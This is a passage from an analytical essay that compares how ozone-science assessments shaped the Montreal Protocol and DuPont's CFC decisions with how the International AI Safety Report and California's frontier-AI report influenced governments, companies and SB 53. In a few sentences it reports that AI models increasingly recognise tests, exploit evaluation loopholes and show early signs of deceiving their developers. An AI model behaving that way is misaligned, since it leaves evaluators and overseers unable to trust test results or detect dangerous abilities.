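The first step turns ozone into ordinary oxygen, and the second frees the chlorine atom to repeat the process, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that damages DNA and causes skin cancer.

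Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in 1974, before anyone had observed any ozone loss. According to *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, they calculated that if CFC production grew by 10% a year until 1990 and then levelled off, the world would lose 5–7% of its ozone by 1995 and 30–50% by 2050.

### What the assessments found

For several years, new research made the danger look smaller. The US National Academy of Sciences at one point predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, and in 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider controls. The academy's 1982 report lowered the figure to 5–9%, according to a chronology by the New Jersey Institute of Technology. By 1983 the estimate was 2–4%, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of DuPont's strategy. The Chemical Manufacturers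 Association also told a UN committee, in *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), that measurements showed a slight increase in ozone during the 1970s, though its method could not detect a trend smaller than 1–2% a decade.

In 1984 NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration launched a larger review with partners including two UN agencies, the West German research ministry and the European Commission. About 150 scientists from various countries worked on it for more than a year under American leadership. Their report, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, ran to nearly 1,100 pages. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later described the state of knowledge to the Senate. According to his book *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global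 loss for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions. The danger was that emissions would grow. When DuPont's own scientists ran similar models with rising CFC production, almost every scenario ended in a significant loss of ozone.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower in early spring than it had been in the 1960s, a drop the models had not predicted. Satellite data had not revealed this "ozone hole" because the satellites' software rejected readings so far below the expected range. During the treaty negotiations, most scientists still regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

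NASA sponsored the Ozone Trends Panel to check another surprising result, a NASA scientist's report in June 1987 that satellite data showed a 4% loss of ozone over seven years. The panel reviewed all the earlier measurements from the air and the ground, and added new ones from a 1987 expedition to Antarctica. In March 1988 it announced that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3% since 1969, and by up to 6% in winter. The decline was slower than the satellite data had suggested, but the models had not predicted it. The panel also concluded that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the Antarctic hole.

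Robert Watson, a co-author of the panel's report, told a congressional hearing in 1995 that hundreds of scientists from rich and poor countries had written and peer-reviewed the whole series of assessments, and that some of them had started as sceptics. *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995), an article in the American Institute of Physics newsletter FYI, records his testimony.

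### How the findings entered the treaty talks

Negotiations on binding limits opened in December 1986, and the United States proposed a long-term cut of 95%. The European Community (EC), then a group of twelve countries, was the main opponent. Benedick says the EC relied largely on data from a few chemical companies, and that American delegates once came across an official EC instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

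In April 1987 the UN Environment Programme brought scientists together to compare their models for the negotiators. UNEP reported that every control strategy they examined still led to some ozone loss, but that a true global freeze on the main chemicals would keep the loss below 2% by 2050. Governments could cite the remaining loss to argue for deep cuts, or its small size to argue for a freeze. The comparison at least gave both sides the same numbers, and Benedick considers such a shared body of data a precondition for the agreement.

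The resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, froze CFC production at 1986 levels and required a 50% cut by 1998. Governments signed it before anyone had confirmed ozone loss outside Antarctica.

The influence of *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* is hard to separate from that of the ozone hole. Maxwell and Briscoe credit the hole with breaking the political stalemate, because a "hole" alarmed the public as a declining trend could not. But the hole did not persuade every government. Britain, whose scientists had discovered it, still strongly opposed controls in 1985 and stopped funding the team that year, a cut Benedick attributes to political motives. American chemical manufacturers, who wanted the question settled either way, paid for the work instead.

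The US government also had a reason to seek a treaty regardless of new evidence. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on its own 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous. In a settlement, the agency agreed to decide on domestic controls by 1986. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* says the Reagan administration knew that, without a treaty, American companies would be the only ones barred from using CFCs.

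Part of Europe's shift toward stricter controls had a procedural cause. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, notes that a committee of the past, present and future chairs of the EC's environment ministers drafted the Community's positions. The chair changed every six months, and once Britain had rotated off, the committee could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full council. Britain changed its position later. A national group of scientists, the Stratospheric Ozone Review Group, reported in 1987 and 1988, and in March 1989 the twelve EC countries agreed to ban the chemicals. A British shift in response to British scientists would fit the experiments in which policymakers gave extra weight to experts from their own country, though the Ozone Trends Panel had also reported by then.

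The panel's findings had a more visible effect on stated policy. In September 1988, EPA head Lee Thomas cited them when he said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Montreal limits (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). In June 1990, treaty members meeting in London agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The protocol provided for this by requiring regular assessments by expert panels and allowing members to tighten the limits in response. Critics of AI evaluations complain that there is no such procedure for responding to a worrying test result.

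The treaty's deadlines depended on industry as well as on scientific findings. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that after 1987 they followed companies' progress with substitutes. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they depended on manufacturers to tell them what was feasible.

### DuPont keeps its promise, in part

DuPont's promise let the company decide when the evidence had become credible. DuPont helped pay for university research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned of the economic cost, estimating that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

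Johnson Wax, a consumer goods company that bought CFCs for its aerosols, said in 1975 that it would stop using them, and other brands followed before the EPA banned most of the remaining aerosol uses in 1978. Smith (1998), a study of the ethics of DuPont's strategy, estimates that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. In 1980 DuPont helped to found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. When official estimates of ozone loss fell and the new Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation, DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

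DuPont first changed its position in 1986. In June, Joe Steed, the environmental manager of its CFC division, and Mac McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, reviewed the evidence using models like those in *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. They also had new production figures, which showed that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. They concluded that producers should hold output at existing levels, and senior managers agreed. In September, the Alliance and then DuPont announced support for international limits.

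DuPont still rejected a phase-out. In early 1988 three US senators reminded the company of its promise and asked it to stop production. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper highly critical of the company. DuPont held that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March. McFarland, the panel's only member from industry, joined Steed in recommending that DuPont curtail production, and management accepted within a week. On 24 March Heckert told the senators that DuPont would phase out production completely because of the panel's report. He gave no date, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. The company later set a target of 2000.

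DuPont did not fully keep its promise. It was still making CFCs in 1995, and said that governments and customers had asked it to continue because some uses had no substitute. By then, it said, it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986.

### Evidence, profit or the threat of regulation

DuPont's executives said they had based the decision on science alone. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences during the week of the decision. Haas also gives scientists the leading role, arguing that an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared their concern, changed the positions of both the US government and DuPont. Even in his account, the network used more than persuasion, because its members also gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions.

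Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on money and regulation. CFCs had become a poor business, with too many factories and prices that had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay those prices while CFCs remained on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and preferred a treaty that bound its foreign competitors too.

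Smith points out that the CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, so a popular version of this argument, in which DuPont changed sides because its patents were running out, is almost certainly wrong. DuPont also did not have a replacement ready for every use. In 1988 company officials thought alternatives for refrigeration and other key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

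When DuPont made its decision in 1986, the European producers could read the same assessment, and Maxwell and Briscoe think they had the same long-term interest in substitutes. Yet they accepted limits reluctantly, and only at levels that left room for growth. Their governments had rejected the American approach to aerosols, so they had more of their existing market to protect and less to fear from national regulation. This suggests the published science alone was not enough to change a producer's position in 1986. The comparison is imperfect because DuPont may also have had better scientists in its CFC division.

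DuPont's decision in March 1988 is better evidence that an assessment mattered. CFC prices and the prospects for substitutes can hardly have changed in the twenty days between Heckert's refusal and his announcement. The Senate ratified the Montreal Protocol that month, but DuPont already supported the treaty. The panel's report was the important new development, so it probably explains the timing of the decision and why DuPont went beyond the treaty's 50% cut, which had not yet taken effect.

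Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had already decided in 1986 to move into substitutes, and that the report only hastened its plans. They add that its officials knew the findings would soon bring tighter rules. On this account, the report influenced DuPont partly because the company expected governments to act on it. DuPont's spending on substitutes gives this account some support. According to Smith, until 1988, when the treaty had assured a market, this spending was less than half the share of sales that the company usually devoted to research. Falkner reports that DuPont committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

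These explanations are largely compatible. The assessments changed what DuPont's scientists advised, while weak profits and the prospect of regulation made the advice easy for managers to accept. CFCs accounted for only about 2% of the company's sales. An AI developer that received an equally bad finding about its main product would have much more to lose by acting on it.

### The people who did not change their minds

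Opponents of controls inside the Reagan administration made their main attempt to weaken the treaty in 1987. They had some success in April, when the United States lowered its proposed long-term cut from 95% to 50%. Later they tried to reverse the American position and have Benedick dismissed. They belittled the science and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed this suggestion, and Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls.

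Benedick gives no indication that these officials came to accept the evidence. They lost because the president overruled them, which resembles how policy brokers bring about policy change in the advocacy coalition framework.

The dispute returned after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. By then President George H. W. Bush had moved the American deadline forward from 2000 to the end of 1995, and other countries had followed. Tom DeLay, the House majority whip, proposed to repeal the EPA's authority to carry out the protocol, and John Doolittle introduced a bill to restore the 2000 deadline. Either measure would have amounted to American withdrawal from the protocol, according to an account reproduced in *junk science on ozone* (Quiggin, 2003).

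At a House hearing on the bills in September 1995, the physicist Fred Singer testified that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion and that the assessments had ignored contrary evidence. The astrophysicist Sallie Baliunas said she had been discouraged from work that might contradict the accepted theory. Several critics argued that Bush had changed the deadline because of a February 1992 NASA press release that warned of a possible ozone hole over the Northern Hemisphere. Watson replied that the release was not wrong and that a media event was unlikely to have swayed the world's scientists. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont's executives had urged the EPA to speed up the timetable in 1991, before the NASA release.

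Industry now testified against the sceptics. Kevin Fay, who had led the Alliance since the 1980s, told the hearing that in 1980 its members had expected careful research to disprove the theory. He said that taking part in the WMO assessment published in 1986 had convinced them that continued growth in CFCs could cause serious harm. His testimony is useful evidence that their beliefs changed, but by then they also had a strong interest in keeping the phase-out, since DuPont alone had invested more than $500 million in alternatives by 1993.

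Neither bill became law. Three weeks after the hearing, Molina and Rowland won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 tons in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. A 2018 assessment found that the ozone layer had begun to recover.

### When assessments have influence

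Political scientists have compared assessments of several global environmental problems to learn why some affect policy and others do not. *Global environmental assessments* (Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson, 2006) finds that users must see an assessment as salient, meaning relevant to a decision they face; credible as science; and legitimate, meaning that its authors worked fairly and considered the users' own concerns. *Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues) stresses that each audience judges these qualities for itself, so the same report can satisfy one group and fail with another.

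The Ozone Trends Panel met all three conditions for DuPont. Its findings bore directly on the company's promise, and McFarland had taken part in the work and could vouch for it to his managers. Watson told the 1995 hearing that industry and the Soviet Union were both sceptical at first and became "key players" once their scientists joined the assessments. The critics in Congress read much the same science, but they claimed that dissent had been suppressed, which shows that they considered the process neither credible nor legitimate.

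The conditions can become circular if researchers treat an audience's action as evidence that it found a report credible. DuPont, for example, stood to gain from regulation and might have called almost any competent report credible. A fair test would record what the audience thought of the report's authors and methods before the audience knew the findings.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. In 1987 Benedick proposed an intergovernmental body to assess climate change, because he thought governments would respect a large and diverse group of scientists more than the small, self-selected one then doing the work. Some officials who usually opposed environmental rules liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science, and environmental groups feared it for much the same reason. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which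 began work in 1988, is an early precedent for the government-commissioned International AI Safety Report.

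## The International AI Safety Report and the governments that commissioned it

In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries that attended, together with the EU and the UN, agreed to support a scientific report on what advanced AI could do and what harm it might cause. Britain's AISI runs the report's secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is the chair.

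*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) brought together 75 experts in six months, in time for a second summit, held in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors and came out shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025. A year later, more than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which appeared just before a summit in Delhi. All three editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and none recommends a policy.

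### Who writes it, and how they handle disagreement

About 30 governments, including China's, each nominate an expert to an advisory panel, as do the EU, the UN and, since 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The nominees comment on drafts but cannot veto any of the text, and nominating someone does not commit a government to the report's conclusions. Bengio writes that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, companies, civil society organisations and a group of senior researchers reviewed the combined version. The writers decided which comments to accept.

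Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence because they do so much of the research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the reviewers of the 2025 edition. The report marks with an asterisk any reference published by an AI company, and any preprint if at least half of its authors work for one. Readers can therefore check how much a judgement depends on the industry's evidence.

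Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report usually describes the range of opinion. Its 2025 edition, led by Bengio, says that some experts find it implausible that people might lose control of AI systems within several years, some find it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is honest, but it lets officials on either side quote the experts who agree with them.

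Panel members could also have a dissent printed in the interim report, but only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, did so. He thought the tone was too negative and warned that it might lead policymakers to think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on human rights and on AI's effects on education and democracy. The 2026 edition instead concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or the environment, partly to complement a separate UN scientific panel.

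### How the judgements changed

Between May 2024 and February 2026 the writers became more concerned about two risks in particular.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks | AI could find and exploit some vulnerabilities by itself, but could not beat human experts | Strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but no reported attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish |
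| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that existing systems posed this risk | One system sometimes planned better than experts with internet access, but its practical value to novices was uncertain | Several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices |

The report's January 2025 cyber judgement drew on tests from outside the AI companies. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, success rates rose from 10% for a model released in March 2024 to 17.5% for one released in June. In a test based on a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, OpenAI's GPT-4o detected 21% of the vulnerabilities and its successor o1 detected 79%. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute helped to develop one of the cyber benchmarks in the 2026 edition and was also one of the report's writers, so the evaluators and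 the people assessing their work overlapped somewhat.

The headline figures are hard to compare between editions. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers planted for the final of the DARPA competition. The earlier figure, 79%, came from a different test. It compares models on material from the competition, whereas the later figure describes a competitor's complete system, with conventional security tools, working on real software.

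Outside testers could show that AI systems were getting better at hacking, but evidence about actual attacks came largely from developers, which could see who was using their systems. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. The January 2025 judgement about biology depended even more on industry. The report's figures on language models came from OpenAI, whose tests showed accuracy on questions about releasing biological weapons rising from 15% to 80% between GPT-4o and o1. The main new development in 2026 was that companies had released models with extra safeguards after their own tests. Companies have little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger, though a suspicious reader might think that doing so makes their products look powerful.

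The 2026 edition used METR's time horizon for software work. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), instead mentioned tasks of "multiple hours". Both statements are defensible, since the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. A minister who read only the press release could easily have overestimated what AI could do unsupervised.

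An annual report also dates quickly. The 2025 edition was completed on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He was publicly admitting that a test result had overturned his expectation, but he did not have to give up a position, since he already considered rapid progress possible and its risks serious.

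The team published two updates in late 2025 to keep up. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the writers justified the October update by arguing that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The 2026 edition still considered only evidence published before December 2025. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, several times the report's two-hour figure.

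### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems can improve suddenly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. If governments act early, they may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, and the 2026 edition adds that such measures can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to prevent harm.

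A simple calculation shows why two officials can accept the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a harm of 20 units, and that both officials put the chance that the danger is real at 10%. Acting now costs 1. If *q* is the chance that clear evidence of a real danger arrives in time to adopt the safeguard, the expected cost of waiting is

0.1 × [*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 20]

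Waiting is the better choice if *q* is above about 53% and the worse one if it is below. The expected loss from waiting is 0.29 when *q* is 90% and 1.24 when *q* is 40%. A new test showing that models have become more capable may raise the 10%, but it does not measure how much warning the officials will get.

The 2026 edition reports that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If this continues, officials who wait for clearer evidence may instead get less, at least from tests before release.

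Bengio's 2025 report describes two partial solutions without choosing between them. Some companies and governments are developing plans that prescribe specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. Others would require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The second approach moves the burden of proof from whoever suspects a danger to the developer, as the ControlAI adviser who criticised evaluations wanted.

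According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a UN panel described the same problem in July 2026, warning that by the time conclusive evidence reaches governments, they may have lost their chance to act. Bengio co-chairs that panel too, so its agreement with the earlier reports is not independent confirmation.

### Ministers who already agreed

Ministers from Britain, France, South Korea and India praised the report in forewords, and each stressed aims their government already had. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, mentioned model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but also asked for fair access to computing power and data for poorer countries. None of the ministers named a decision they had made, changed or abandoned because of the report.

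This is weak evidence of influence, especially in Britain, which started the project and set up AISI before the scientists had reported anything. The British forewords became more optimistic as the evidence of risk grew. In May 2024 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called AI safety "a shared global issue". In January 2025 her successor, Peter Kyle, writing with France's AI minister, called AI the defining opportunity of a generation. In 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, presented a shared understanding of the technology as a way to build trust, increase adoption and bring prosperity. The trend is limited evidence, because Britain changed government in July 2024 and forewords are ceremonial. Still, one would not expect the forewords to become more optimistic if the findings were determining the ministers' message.

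The report could not have shaped the main terms of the EU's AI Act, because negotiators agreed on them in December 2023, five months before the interim report. The two texts also use "systemic risk" differently. In the Act it refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, while in the report it refers to the effects of widespread use of AI, such as job losses. The report may have had more influence on how officials apply the Act, because Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office sat on the panel. Evidence of this would be a rule or guideline that relied on a particular finding and differed from what officials had planned before they read it.

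An assessment's influence depends on its legitimacy, credibility and relevance, and the report does better on the first two than on the third. The panel of nominees makes it more legitimate, and the review process makes it more credible. But it is relevant only if someone has a decision to make. The Montreal Protocol had a procedure for acting on new assessments, while the AI report has no comparable procedure for new editions. Bengio told Transformer that progress in managing the risks was lagging behind the technology, which put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He did not expect the Delhi summit to produce a treaty, but hoped it would help governments coordinate informally.

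### The United States steps back

The 2024 and 2025 editions both list Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department on the advisory panel. The Trump administration took office in January 2025, and a few weeks later Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* quotes him warning that regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe.

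The declaration was a political statement, separate from the scientific report, and a government could easily support one and reject the other, as Britain did. It had published the report less than two weeks before the summit but, like the US, declined to sign the declaration. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported that Britain was unwilling to explain why.

Vance's argument is about the cost of regulation and the danger of losing the AI race, and better evidence of what AI can do does not rebut it. Someone who shares his priorities might accept every test result in the report and conclude that the country should move faster. In the advocacy coalition framework, such priorities are policy core beliefs.

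Other critics reject the report's premises on scientific grounds. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has called warnings that AI threatens human existence "complete B.S." Evidence could in principle settle more of this dispute. Bengio argues that several concerns were only theoretical until 2025, when researchers began to see early signs of deception and cheating in the most advanced models. A sceptic can reply that the testers created the conditions in which the models behaved that way. This is another case of Leicht's rabbit-duck problem. No evidence has emerged that the report changed LeCun's or Vance's mind.

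The United States does not appear on the panel list in the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the report, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and the administration's reasons remain unclear. The administration may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies and agreements more generally, as it did from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

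The timing makes the second explanation more likely. Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" a year before the 2026 edition existed, and the main change between Khan's participation and the refusal to sign was the new administration. The comments on drafts show that some American officials still read the science. Whether it affected their beliefs is unknown, because neither their comments nor their earlier views are public.

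## California's expert report, between a veto and a law

On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill to stop advanced AI models from causing catastrophes, and asked three scholars to advise him on safeguards. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The scholars' report came out between the two decisions and, unlike the International AI Safety Report, went to a politician who had asked for it and would soon decide on a bill. Both the evidence and the bill had changed by the time Newsom signed, so it is hard to tell which change led him to sign.

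### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 covered the developers of the largest AI models and the companies that supplied the computing power to train them. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). If such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have held the developer liable. The Hill reported that the bill also sought safety tests before release. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter who writes the newsletter thezvi, described its main effect more mildly, as requiring a company that spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and obey a set of safety protocols.

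The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In August 2024, according to Bustamante's summary for a European legal newsletter, Wiener took advice from industry and removed a proposed state Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. The amended version passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

These concessions did not win over the bill's main critics, who included academics in favour of open-source AI and many smaller technology companies. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, criticised the bill (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The bill's supporters came from across the political spectrum and included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

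Unlike Lofgren, Newsom did not doubt the danger. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a system, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of what AI systems could do and how fast that was changing.

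The Office of Senator Scott Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support, saying that leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Wiener also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough. Those criticisms are compatible, because a bill can cover too few models and still require too much of their developers. But Newsom did not say what evidence would persuade him to accept similar duties later.

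### The working group and its evidence

Newsom announced the expert group along with the veto, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. He chose Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had opposed the bill. In 2025 she was working at the AI company World Labs, and Cuéllar sat on the board of another, Inflection AI. This could lead a sceptic to suspect that Newsom had picked advisers who would support his veto, but the group sent its March 2025 draft to reviewers with very different views, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who considers estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe meaningless.

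The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. It takes no position on any bill. It recommends that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, and that the state collect reports of harm. The report calls this approach "trust but verify".

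California's expert report relied on Bengio's International AI Safety Report for the general state of the science and adopted its account of the evidence dilemma. This is a clearer sign of the international report's influence than the ministers' forewords were, because Newsom's advisers used it to prepare advice for a governor who could sign a law.

They also added a section on what had changed since the veto. Most of its evidence of danger came from developers' system cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of a model when they release it. In February 2025 OpenAI rated as medium the risks of its models helping with weapons of mass destruction, helping with cyberattacks and acting without human oversight. Anthropic wrote that its next model would quite probably need stronger safeguards, which its policy required for any model that could significantly help people with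 basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. In April OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's forecast is the most persuasive evidence, because the company made it before it had the result. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with the extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But Anthropic had set the threshold, run the tests and judged the outcome itself. Bommasani and colleagues rely mostly on system cards, but they also cite a separate study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. They report new signs of models deceiving their developers and recognising when they are being tested, though they describe the effects so far as benign.

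The report calls current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc" and describes the evidence on biological attacks, hacking and loss of control as growing but inconclusive. Independent evaluations thus supplied little of the new evidence that reached Newsom, and they appeared in the report mainly among its recommendations.

### How SB 53 differed

Wiener based the new bill on the report, worked with Newsom's office and appealed directly to the major AI companies, according to a news article that the blog meetrajeshwar (2025) reposted as *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*. The table shows the main differences between the two bills.

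| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers submit them to the attorney general | Developers publish them and must follow them |
| Tests before release | Required | Developers describe how they assess and handle severe risks |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Legal penalties | Liability if a model causes harm or an imminent threat | Civil penalties for breaking the law's own rules |
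| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | An existing emergency office receives incident reports |
| Suppliers of computing power | Must adopt safeguards | No duties |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and provides for a public computing cluster (Fortune, 2025). The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law every year (Governor of California, 2025). This procedure is weaker than the Montreal Protocol's for acting on new assessments, because the California legislature has to pass another bill to update the law.

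Before the new bill reached Newsom, it lost an important provision that would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety plans. The attorney general would have received the results. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records this history and suggests that several such proposals failed because California had no rules on who could conduct an AI audit or what standards auditors had to apply. The final law therefore left out one of the more expensive ways to follow the advice of Newsom's advisers, who had named outside evaluations among the best ways to make the industry more transparent.

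### Evidence or a weaker bill

Newsom had already accepted that advanced AI was dangerous when he vetoed SB 1047. His signing a bill a year later therefore does not show that he had changed his mind about the risk, only that he responded differently to a particular set of duties.

His stated objections explain little of this. SB 53 also covers only the developers of the most advanced and expensive systems, and its duties do not depend on whether someone uses a model for critical decisions or sensitive data. If those objections had decided his 2024 veto, he should have raised them again in 2025. The report may have persuaded him to accept such limits, since Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds based on computing power or numbers of users as imperfect but often necessary. It is at least as likely that he minded the limits less once the duties were less burdensome.

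SB 53 was also politically much easier to sign. Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it. Wiener had removed the liability for harm, the required tests and the shutdown requirement, the provisions with the most serious consequences for companies.

The bill's weaker requirements therefore explain Newsom's decision to sign better than the report does. The report's influence is clearer in the law's content, because the main duties follow its recommendations on disclosure and incident reporting, and Newsom later wrote that SB 53 built on them. The report may also have let him change course without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. The legislature did not send him SB 1047 again in 2025 with the new evidence attached, which would have been a clear test of whether that evidence had changed his mind.

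### Companies and federal politicians

Anthropic changed its position more than any other large developer. In March 2024 it expected the law to require outside testing of AI models eventually, but thought it was not yet obvious which rules would work. In 2025 it was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to regulate advanced models like aircraft, with compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and the power to block or reverse a release. He said his view had changed because dangers once abstract were now "clearly here". Self-interest may also have contributed, since a compulsory test would bind Anthropic's competitors too, as a treaty on CFCs bound DuPont's.

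OpenAI's change in position is less clear. While the legislature was considering SB 53, Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, argued for national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. After the signing, an OpenAI spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that SB 53 could help to align state and federal policy "if implemented correctly". Meta did not publicly argue against SB 53, although its chief scientist had criticised SB 1047, but it may have stayed silent only because the new law was easy to obey.

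The Trump administration and leading Republicans wanted to pause state AI laws. Their opposition did not depend much on the evidence, since a system card does not address whether California or Congress should regulate the industry. Even so, in June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to hire federally licensed outside auditors twice a year.

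### Whether evidence must come first

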